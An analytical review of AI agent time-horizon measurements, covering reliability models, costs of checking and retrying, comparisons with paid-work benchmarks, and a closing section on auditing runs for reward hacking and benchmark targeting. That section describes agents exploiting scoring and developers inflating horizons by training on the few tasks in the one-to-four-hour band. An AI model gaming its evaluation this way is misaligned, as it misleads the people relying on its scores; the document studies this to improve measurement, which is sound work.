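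Refitting also can't extend the data to month-long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relation between human time and difficulty to stay straight beyond the 30 hours that the suite covers. It was flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and every result on the present suite is compatible with it later flattening again or turning steep. If it turned steep at 40 hours, models could improve as quickly as before while their horizons almost stopped growing. If it flattened, horizons might jump from a week to several months within a single generation of models.

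Longer tasks are the only remedy, and they are difficult to build and time. METR already relies on time estimates for most tasks of eight hours or more, and timing a month-long task would require paying several skilled people for a month each. Kinniment and colleagues, who have since added longer tasks, report that capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even as they improve rapidly.

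Nguyen and Fithian list five conditions that a measure of this kind must meet, but their statistics address only two: that human time predicts difficulty, and that equal steps in human time mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. They assume that a single number can describe a model's ability, that human time has a clear meaning across tasks, and that the tasks represent the real work people want to know about. A better statistical model might test the first of these assumptions on the same data. Testing the last requires results from work that METR's suite leaves out.

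## Models of reliability: when 50 percent success is not enough

An agent that completes half its tasks can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on how much harm its failures do. A developer notices at once when a program crashes, and loses a few minutes. But if an agent pays part of a company's staff the wrong salary, months may pass before anybody notices, and fixing the mistake can cost more than the payroll work did. In the note for METR (2026), Kwa's threshold of 98% or more is meant for tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify.

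A short calculation shows how such a threshold arises. Suppose a person costs 1 to do a task and an agent costs 0.05, in line with Kwa and colleagues' finding that most successful runs cost less than a tenth of a human engineer's pay. Assume also that the person makes no mistakes, nobody checks the agent's result, and a failure costs L. Using the agent then costs 0.05 + (1 − p)L on average, where p is its chance of success. This is cheaper than using the person only if the failure rate, 1 − p, is below 0.95/L. If a failure costs 10 times as much as the person, the agent needs a success rate above 90.5%. If it costs 48 times as much, the agent needs a rate above 98%. At 50% success, the agent saves money only if a failure costs less than 1.9 times as much as the person.

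### Horizons at other success rates

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons, so anyone who wants a 98% or 99% horizon has to assume a formula for how success falls with task length. METR's logistic curve provides one. With h as the 50% horizon, the curve becomes log(p/(1−p)) = β·log₂(h/t), and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

t = h · 2^(−log(p/(1−p))/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope β on the original suite at roughly 0.6.

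Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler formula. Suppose that an agent which has got through part of a task has the same chance of failing in the next minute, however far it has come. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, calls this a constant hazard rate. Success then halves with every additional h of task length:

p = 2^(−t/h), and so t = h · log₂(1/p)

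In Ord's model, an agent's 50% horizon is a half-life, measured by how long tasks take humans. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is always 1/69 of it. Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of steps and the agent has to get every one right. This also explains why an agent with a 50% horizon of one day can't match that success rate on two-day tasks by working for longer. If it has a 50% chance of completing the first day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both days' work.

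For GPT-5, METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The logistic curve fits both estimates if β is 1.39/log₂(137/25), or 0.56. The half-life formula uses only the 50% horizon.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 min | 137 min |
| 80% | 44 min | 25 min |
| 90% | 21 min | 9 min |
| 98% | 4 min | 69 seconds |
| 99% | 2 min | 29 seconds |

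Under either formula, an agent that completes two-hour tasks half the time is 98% reliable only on tasks of a few minutes or less. That may partly explain why people still write their own emails even if AI can do hour-long tasks, a question raised by the research group Epoch AI.

### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Ord found that the half-life formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, fitted METR's early data about as well as the logistic curve, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's figure was 15. The gap is larger for GPT-5, but the predicted 44 minutes falls within METR's 95% interval, which ran from 8 to 65 minutes according to the LessWrong user tdko.

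Human baseliners' results depart from the formula more clearly. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate implies a success rate of 0.4% at 12 hours. The actual rate was above 20%. (Ord's paper gives the implied rate as 6.25%, which is the result of halving the success rate each time the task length doubles, whereas the formula squares it.) Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier mistakes.

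In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord no longer considered constant hazard likely. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a number k for how the hazard changes during a task. A k of 1 means constant hazard, and a lower k means the hazard falls as the agent gets further into the task. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had about 0.37. Compared with constant hazard, a falling hazard gives better odds of success on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and worse odds on shorter ones, which makes the 99% horizon even shorter.

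However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a success curve cannot establish that risk falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have one of eight hours. The agent's 50% horizon is then an hour and a half and its success rate at 12 hours is 18%, much like the human results. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier half, so the average success rate falls slowly. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. More generally, Zhao shows that a logistic curve is compatible with falling, constant or rising risk whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

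Repeated runs on the same task are more informative because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao used METR's repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. On the old suite, the estimated hazard rose for all five frontier models. On the new suite, it rose in nine of ten estimates, but in none when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. These estimates also assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

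Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where a program can check every step, and found that it did not hold. The model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. A follow-up experiment traced most of the difference to the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Arithmetic chains are very different from software projects, but *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports something similar for agents that use tools. The share of runs in which GLM-4.5 Air stopped before finishing the first subtask rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones. Long tasks thus seem to be harder from the start.

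Direct tests of how success falls with task length give conflicting results. *Beyond pass@1* reports a faster decline than a constant hazard predicts, citing Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 22% of long tasks against a predicted 33%. But the average over all ten models fell only from 76% to 51% on tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard would predict about a third. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also concludes that the hazard accelerates. It projects success rates of 42% over eight steps and 24% over a hundred from an average reliability of 61% per step. An agent with exactly that reliability would complete eight steps only 2% of the time, so the projection presumably averages over very unequal agents or tasks. The same mixing makes METR's curve hard to interpret.

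*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a forum post, instead supposes that a long task is hard because it is more likely to contain one very hard step. Success then depends only on whether the agent can manage the hardest step, and its probability is h/(h + t), where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the task's length. An agent would complete tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon 33% of the time, compared with 25% under constant hazard. The formula is a logistic curve with a fixed slope. On a scale where the predicted slope is 1, METR's data gave slopes between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models and 0.56 for people. Ord replied that it would be more natural to require the agent to pass every step, with some steps harder than others, and called constant hazard a first approximation that better models should eventually improve on. Constant hazard remains a useful rule of thumb, though it probably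 overestimates success on short tasks.

### The widening gap between 50% and 80%

Claude Opus 4.6 fits the half-life formula much worse than GPT-5 does. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. The March 2026 correction lowered the 50% horizon to 12 hours and, as tdko noted, slightly raised the 80% horizons of recent models. The 80% horizon is now roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon, while a constant hazard rate would imply an 80% horizon of almost four hours. A logistic curve through both figures has a slope of about 0.4 and a 99% horizon of around 15 seconds. That is shorter than GPT-5's 29 seconds, even though Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is five times as long.

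The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has widened in METR's published figures. The 50% horizon was four times the 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 5.5 times for GPT-5, and nearly 11 times for Opus 4.5 on the old task suite. The Decoder noted at the time that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models.

Much of the widening may come from the shape of the curve, because the ratio fell to about four when Barry removed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes. If the agent really does fail such tasks occasionally, anyone who needs high reliability should still count those failures, but they are weak evidence of how it performs on tasks of one or two hours.

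### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon

To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 different tasks with no failures, because an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass all 300 tasks 5% of the time. Kwa also estimates that about 300 tasks are needed for each band of task length, which is more than TH1.1 has in total. METR adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time. If 2% of them are broken, no agent can score above 98%, and every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

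Without such data, the 99% horizon depends on the assumed curve. Ord notes that the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the logistic one, though the two curves fit METR's data about equally well. The horizon also depends on the slope. GPT-5's published figures predate METR's March 2026 correction, and Zhao's refit of the same model is steeper. With Zhao's slope and a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the logistic 99% horizon is more than two minutes, over four times the figure in the table above.

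Even at 80% reliability, a slightly better agent can have a much longer horizon. This is because many 80% horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises with task length.

### How far a stricter threshold delays the forecast

METR's main reply to critics relies on the fact that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in parallel. If horizons at higher success rates follow the same trend, a stricter threshold delays the forecast without changing its direction. Ord calculated that, with a doubling time of seven months, the 80%, 90%, 99%, and 99.9% horizons reach a given length about one, two, four, and six years after the 50% horizon, respectively.

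The following dates for a one-month horizon start from Opus 4.6. "Logistic" refers to the curve through its two published figures.

| Success rate and formula | Doublings behind the 50% horizon | One-month horizon, doubling every 7 months | One-month horizon, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | May 2028 | April 2027 |
| 80%, constant hazard | 1.6 | April 2029 | October 2027 |
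| 80%, logistic | 3.4 | May 2030 | April 2028 |
| 99%, constant hazard | 6.1 | December 2031 | February 2029 |
| 99%, logistic | about 11.4 | early 2035 | autumn 2030 |

A delay of one to seven years matters a great deal for planning, but it is no reason to think that reliable month-long work is out of reach. The dates assume that horizons at different reliability thresholds keep growing at the same rate, and METR's recent figures support that assumption less well than its long-run trend does. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.6 a year later, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold, doubling about every three months, while the 80% horizon grew a little more than fourfold, doubling about every five months. Two models measured on different task suites cannot establish that the growth rates are diverging, but forecasters have weaker grounds for applying the fast recent growth rate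 to reliable work.

### When checking and retrying make up for failures

Defenders of the 50% horizon also argue that an unreliable agent is useful if people can cheaply tell its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent tries a task once, at 5% of the cost of having a person do it. A person then checks the result and does the task if the agent has failed. Let p be the agent's chance of success and v the cost of checking as a share of the cost of doing the task. The average cost, as a share of the same amount, is 0.05 + v + (1 − p), which is below 1 whenever p is greater than 0.05 + v. An agent that succeeds half the time saves money as long as checking costs less than 45% of doing the work.

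| Agent's success rate | Cost if checking costs 5% | Cost if checking costs 20% | Cost if checking costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 98% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

These figures assume that the check catches every failure. If it costs 20% as much as the task and catches nine failures out of ten, and a missed failure costs ten times as much as the task, the average cost at 50% success rises from 0.75 to 1.20, so the person should do the work alone. At 80% success the average cost is 0.63, so the agent is still worth using.

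The argument is strongest for software with good automatic tests, which take almost no effort to run, and weakest for the work Kwa had in mind, where checking is laborious or unreliable. Checking may also take more effort on longer tasks if, as Kwa expects, failures become more complicated. To find out, researchers would need records of how long people spend prompting agents, waiting for them and checking their output.

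Retries seem to offer a way around low success rates. *The Half-Life Tax*, an online calculator, compares the cost of each successful result from an agent with the cost of human work, which it assumes is proportional to task length. If the hazard rate is constant and attempts are independent, an agent needs 2^(t/h) attempts on average, where t is the task length and h is the length at which it succeeds half the time. If checking were free and each attempt cost 5% of the human cost of the task, GPT-5 would be cheaper than a person on tasks of up to ten hours, even though only one in twenty attempts would succeed at that length. If each check also cost 20% of the human cost, the limit would fall to about four and a half hours. The cost of checking therefore matters far more than the cost of running the agent.

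Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, though. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of two-hour tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, its first attempt at a random task has a 50% chance of success, but a second attempt after a failure has only a 17% chance. Retrying is worthwhile only if running and checking the new attempt costs less than 17% of the task, and the agent can never complete more than two thirds of the tasks, however many times it retries. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that also suggests attempts are correlated. The task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, but it would be about seven times shorter if runs were independent. This consistency also helps users, who can learn which kinds of task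 an agent reliably completes and give it only those.

Checking the work in stages may help more than starting again. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task, its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. In the half-life model, GPT-5 has a 93% chance of completing each tenth of a 137-minute task, so a person who checked every tenth would seldom have to send one back. Checking in stages requires someone who can recognize a correct intermediate result and a task with natural places to stop.

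People also fail, which lowers the reliability an agent needs. If a person fails at rate q, with the same consequences, an unchecked agent is cheaper whenever its failure rate is below q + 0.95/L. When failures are extremely costly, 0.95/L is close to zero and the agent only has to be about as reliable as the person. An employer whose staff get 95% of cases right has no reason to demand 99% from a machine. The failure rate of METR's baseliners is a poor estimate of q, because they were new to the tasks and many of them gave up. An employer can see that a task is unfinished and reassign it, but may not notice a wrong answer that looks finished.

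## Comparisons of the task suites with paid work

Forecasts of transformative automation assume that METR's tasks resemble paid work and that AI is improving similarly in occupations the suites leave out.

### What the tasks ask for

METR's tasks are mostly technical, and an agent can do all the HCAST ones by typing into a command line. In one single-step task, the agent picks which of four files is most likely to have a password in it, and one of the files is named credentials.txt. Kwa and colleagues describe an eight-hour task in which the agent has to make a Python program for testing trades on past data up to 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, while keeping all the program's functions. In one RE-Bench problem, the agent gets a language model whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words, are in the wrong order, and it has to restore as much of the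 model's original performance as it can.

The tasks are recognizable technical work, but Kwa and colleagues list five ways the suite differs from real jobs. A program scores every result, which restricts the form of an answer and leaves little need for judgment about what makes a good one. No task involves other agents, whether colleagues or competitors. Few tasks require the agent to use a scarce resource sparingly. Few penalize a single mistake, partly because tasks that do would make human times more expensive to collect. The environment also mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it.

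Automatic scoring probably excludes the most work. METR cannot include a task such as advising a client which of two products to drop, or calming an angry customer, because no program can reliably tell a good result from a bad one. This excludes short tasks as well as long ones, so adding longer tasks does not help. In the note for METR, Kwa mentions another source of bias. Like most benchmark developers, METR mainly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. A suite chosen this way would show rapid progress even if AI made none on other kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved about as fast on the messier half of their tasks as on the rest, though from a lower level. However, even the messier tasks had to be scorable by a program.

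### The people behind the human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), credits METR with being open about its unrealistic tasks but considers its human completion times a bigger problem. METR recruited the HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 baseliners attempted about four tasks each, which Witkin estimates left about three successful times per task. He argues that nobody can generalize from so few people in one social circle to how long a task takes "humans".

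Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more from a task by working slowly, and only the fastest person on each task got the bonus for speed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a baseliner who finished early could start another task at the same hourly rate, with another chance of a bonus. That option is also why some people gave up on tasks early.

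METR's own checks are better evidence that the times are too long. Its staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave baseliners several real issues from one of its own software projects, and the baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. One repair took a baseliner 81 minutes and a maintainer five. Witkin concludes that an agent with a five-hour horizon may be doing only work that a suitable specialist would finish in one hour.

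METR did not comment on the essay before publication. In a note for METR from the same month, Kwa answers several of the same points without mentioning Witkin. Kwa concedes that top engineers would be faster than the baseliners and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25. Kwa thinks it matters most to use the same convention throughout, since a consistent error does not affect the slope of the trend.

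Witkin doubts that the error is consistent across task lengths. A specialist can't save much time on a very short task but may save most of the time on a long one. If so, METR would have overstated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, and the true doubling time would be longer. Kwa replies that the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with length would not change the doubling time much.

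Kwa's reply works better for the long-run trend than for the recent one. If specialists needed only a quarter of the recorded time for 12-hour tasks, but all of it for tasks of a few minutes or less, the horizon would have doubled 12.4 times instead of 14.4 between GPT-2 (two seconds) and Opus 4.6, and the doubling time would be 16% longer. Between GPT-4 (four minutes) and Opus 4.6, the horizon would have doubled 5.5 times instead of 7.5, and the doubling time would be 36% longer. With that adjustment, the trend since GPT-4 would reach a one-month horizon in March 2029 rather than August 2027. Kwa reports a similar concern from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no baselines, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

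Two of Witkin's other criticisms matter less. Witkin is right that METR's published confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about human times, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that including it widens them only slightly. Witkin also suspects that models have memorized many answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the 2025 study, 11 have publicly available solutions online and another 10 consist of public tasks. Barry found that leaving the public tasks out of the newer suite made little difference for most models, though it did for Opus 4.6.

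Witkin's conclusion that nobody can draw anything meaningful from the benchmark is too strong, but the criticism supports METR's own warning that its human times are those of newcomers. The maintainers' times suggest how large the difference between newcomers and maintainers can be.

### Horizons in other fields

A commenter on Witkin's essay asked for concrete predictions about where METR's trend would fail to generalize, and noted that METR had already examined one, that the trend would not extend beyond software. In work for METR in July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using public scores and whatever information they could find about how long the tasks take humans.

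| Field | 50% horizon, early to mid-2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions, competition mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | estimated by a different method | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful estimate | none |

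Kwa and Cheng found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, so METR's software suite does not seem to be an outlier. But the estimates are rough. For the AIME, a competition mathematics exam, they divided the exam's three hours among its 15 questions by assuming the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which is not enough to determine both the position and the slope of a success curve. For these, they used the average slope from METR's own suite. This is a reasonable way to get an estimate, but it assumes that human time predicts success as well in the new field as it does in software.

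Agents were far behind in operating computers, but this only delays the forecast. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind. If the gap has stayed the same, a projection from Opus 4.6 at seven months per doubling puts a one-month horizon in August 2031 for computer use, compared with May 2028 for software. At 3.6 months per doubling, the dates are December 2028 and April 2027. The gap might also close quickly. OSWorld is one of the computer-use benchmarks, and OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, a narrow fault that better vision could fix. Kwa and Cheng had too few fields with short horizons to say whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate.

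Self-driving is a bigger problem for anyone who extends the software trend to the whole economy. Its horizon doubles 0.6 times a year, so it takes five and a half years to grow tenfold, while a horizon that doubles every seven months takes less than two. The gap between fields with such different growth rates widens every year, so a fixed delay can't correct for it. Physical work in general may be a long way behind. Kwa estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

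The comparison left out most highly paid work. Kwa and Cheng noted that the two most common well-paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. Apart from self-driving, all their evidence came from benchmarks, which they expected to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field. They did not know how large that difference was, or whether it was a constant factor or slower growth on real tasks.

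*WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to 17 unusual machine learning problems. In one, a model must write a program that learns from only 1,000 examples to recognize which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of random points. The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. On METR's suite, the same two models have horizons of about four minutes and 12 hours.

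No person was timed on these problems, so the horizons themselves mean little. The benchmark's developer asked four AI models to estimate how long a typical researcher would need. The developer's own estimates for three of the problems were lower, by a factor of three for the easiest score targets and eight for the hardest. Recalibrating all the human times to fit the developer's estimates made the horizons three to eight times shorter, close to METR's, and lengthened the doubling time by about a fifth, from 4.8 to 5.7 months. This is the kind of error Witkin had in mind, since it grows with task length. The result supports METR's growth rate with separate tasks, but they are also machine learning tasks, so it is almost no evidence about the rest of the economy.

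### Work in which longer tasks are not harder

A horizon is only useful if agents fail more often as tasks get longer. Kwa and Cheng therefore did not estimate horizons from benchmarks where doubling the length of a task raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models. On METR's own suite, the average increase is about 82%.

Questions about videos fell below the minimum. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos of under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success would stay above 50% until videos were about 1,000 minutes long. But the questions are about equally long whatever the length of the video, so a longer video does not add many steps, and the extrapolation does not show that the model had a 16-hour horizon. Kwa and Cheng also ran a smaller model on a benchmark that marks which parts of each video are relevant,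 and found that the length of those parts had little or no effect either.

Nguyen and Fithian cite this result as a case in which human time predicts AI success poorly, but Kwa and Cheng measured the length of the videos and had no human times. A person who can skip through a video may answer in far less time than it takes to watch, so the result is better evidence against using video length as a substitute for human time than against human time itself. Kwa and Cheng also found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. In 2026, Kwa still did not know why.

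Human time was a weak predictor of AI performance in a much larger study of ordinary work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) began with O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of the tasks in each occupation, and kept those on which a language model could plausibly save at least 10% of a worker's time. GPT-5 then turned these into about 12,000 concrete assignments, each described in roughly 150 words with all the necessary information. Each assignment went to five of the study's 41 language models, which answered in at most 700 words. People with experience in the occupation rated the answers, without being told that an AI had written them, and estimated how long the assignment would take a person.

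Workers considered 60% of the answers good enough to use without editing and rated 27% as better than an average worker's. Success fell only slightly with length, by about 6.6 percentage points for an assignment that took ten times as long. In roughly half of the job families, including legal work and health care, Mertens and colleagues could not detect any decline. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, it was four times as steep as their own.

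With such a flat curve, a small improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. The best models succeeded on about 60% of 90-minute assignments in the second quarter of 2024 and on slightly more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Extending the fitted curve to 50% success gives a horizon of about 47 hours for the first date and more than 2,000 hours, a full working year, for the second. Nobody would trust those models with a year-long project, and few of the assignments took longer than a week.

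Mertens and colleagues calculate a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but warn that the figure depends on how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it fell four times as steeply, the same improvement would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. They prefer to report that the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest comparing success rates. If a new AI has a much longer horizon than an old one but is hardly more likely to succeed at tasks of either horizon's length, the longer horizon does not represent much progress.

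Mertens and colleagues considered several possible reasons why their curve is flatter than METR's. Leaving the shortest tasks out of METR's data hardly changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the workers' time estimates could explain the whole difference only if a typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which the researchers find implausible. They think it more likely that ordinary work differs from software tasks with a definite right answer.

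The study's design may also have reduced the drop in AI performance on longer tasks. Many tasks take a long time because people have to find information, open and edit files, or consult others, and the assignments remove all of this. A 20-hour job reduced to a 150-word description and a 700-word answer has probably lost much of the work that made it long. The study is therefore weak evidence that AI could handle 20-hour projects nearly as well as one-hour ones in a real office. It does show that the time a person would need for an assignment is a poor predictor of whether a language model can write an acceptable response to it.

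The two kinds of field call for different forecasts. In computer use, agents had a short but growing horizon, so a forecaster can count the remaining doublings and add a delay. In this study's office assignments, AI does not go from succeeding to failing at any particular task length, so there is no date when month-long work comes within reach. A forecaster can only estimate what share of the work AI does acceptably and how fast that share is rising. Mertens and colleagues project that success rates will reach 88 to 97% by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, and treat this as an upper bound because they expect progress to slow. They still forecast rapid change, but they base it on rising success across tasks of all lengths rather than on a growing horizon.

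### Real freelance projects

Projects that clients have paid for offer a more direct comparison. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, assembled 240 of them, mostly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. One client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human evaluators compare an agent's product with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

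Even this benchmark leaves out a lot of work because nobody could score it under standard conditions. From Upwork's 64 categories, Mazeika and colleagues removed work that requires physical labor, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They also removed back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, and projects that involve interacting with people. The finished benchmark covers 23 categories and leans toward design, video, audio and other visual or multimedia work.

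In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Opus 4.6 reached 4.2% in early 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in a little over a year, compared with a factor of about 1.4 per year in the study by Mertens and colleagues.

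Part of this increase comes from giving the agents more time, software and feedback. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized the work until it met that agent's standards. These changes cannot explain the whole increase, because Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests, though with a larger budget.

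The results for Opus 4.6 show how poorly a software horizon can predict performance on other work. Its horizon on METR's suite was 12 hours, about the length of the median freelance project. If that horizon had applied to freelance work, the model would have completed around half of the projects, but it completed one in 24. Nine months later, the best model still completed slightly less than half. Critics were right that METR's numbers greatly overstated what agents could do for freelance clients in early 2026, but it was also wrong to infer from the low score that such work would stay out of reach for years.

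The Center for AI Safety also tried to estimate horizons from these projects but could not, because models do not succeed less often on projects that take people longer. Some models succeed slightly more often on them. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours. The Center continues to report the automation rate and says the relationship between success and human time may change as models improve.

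The Center's attempt to automate scoring is also relevant to METR's method. The Center built an AI judge that opened each product in the appropriate software, and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its crude 3D model, a mismatch that could be found only by inspecting the 3D model. METR's scoring programs check much more precise requirements, so their errors may be smaller. For work without such requirements, though, an automatic score can exaggerate progress even when it ranks the models correctly.

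How long tasks take people is also a poor guide to which fields are hard for AI. Brand and Burnham compared the Remote Labor Index with two other benchmarks in February 2026. On GDPval, which consists mostly of research and writing tasks from 44 occupations, the best model matched or beat the human expert 74% of the time, and the tasks took people seven hours on average. On APEX-Agents, which has tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law, the best score was 30%, although the tasks took people about two hours. The APEX-Agents tasks were designed to be hard for AI, and the three benchmarks use different scoring, so the exact differences mean little. But they are large enough that it is unsafe to predict performance in one field from a horizon measured in another.

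Brand and Burnham also warn that a high score on any of the three would not mean full automation of the occupations involved. Each task is a single request, usually with everything the agent needs, and nobody asks the client a question or revises the work after feedback. They expect agents that score highly to change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

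A small test at their own organization, Epoch AI, supports the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's real work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. One employer's standard is narrow evidence, but these models were from the same generation as those that had just completed four in ten freelance projects.

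## Audits of agent runs for reward hacking and benchmark targeting

Training on similar tasks (benchmark targeting) and exploiting the scoring (reward hacking) can both make an agent's task horizon overstate its real ability. Auditors can find reward hacking in the record of a run because the agent has to do something improper to get its score. An agent that benefits from targeting really does complete the task, so auditors have to compare its results on different tasks to find evidence of targeting.

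### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

The forum user shash42 made the best-known argument about targeting in *How to game the METR plot* (December 2025). In 2025, the best models had horizons of about one to four hours, and METR's original suite of 170 tasks had only 14 tasks of that length. The HCAST paper describes every task in the collection, and most of the tasks between 1.5 and 3.5 hours long are cybersecurity contests or machine learning engineering. A developer who wanted a longer horizon could write practice problems on these topics, or buy them from a data vendor, and train a model on them.

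The post does not claim that any developer works on these skills for the sake of METR's chart. Developers have other reasons to do so, and OpenAI has openly said that it targets these skills in its Codex models. But if METR measures exactly the skills developers are working on, its trend may not hold for other skills.

By a rough calculation, each extra task a model solves in the one-to-four-hour range adds about 10% to its horizon, because the range covers two doublings and has about seven tasks per doubling. Two extra tasks add 22%, or two months of progress if horizons double every seven months. A developer would have to gain seven tasks, half of those in the range, to create a false doubling. The effect can be larger among longer tasks, where METR has fewer. For example, one reader of the post compared Opus 4.5's success rates with the earlier trend in several bands of task length. By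 that rough comparison, the model was one or two months ahead of the trend, although its headline horizon was four and a half months ahead.

The choice of topics can also make a horizon estimate too short. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours but none of the six tasks between two and four hours, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model on such skills because they are dangerous.

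### Does solving more tasks guarantee exponential growth?

The same post claims that METR's logistic success curve almost automatically produces the exponential trend whenever a new model solves one more task. As evidence, shash42 reproduced the trend from each model's overall accuracy and the distribution of task lengths, with one slope for all models and without using data on which tasks each model had solved.

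To test the claim, suppose a suite has nine tasks that take people 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 minutes, and every model solves all tasks up to some length and fails the rest. Each additional task then doubles the horizon. If models gain one task every six months, the horizon grows 128-fold in 42 months. If they instead need six months to gain the first additional task, 12 for the second and 24 for the third, it grows only eightfold over the same period. The tasks and the curve are the same in both cases, but the horizon grows exponentially only in the first.

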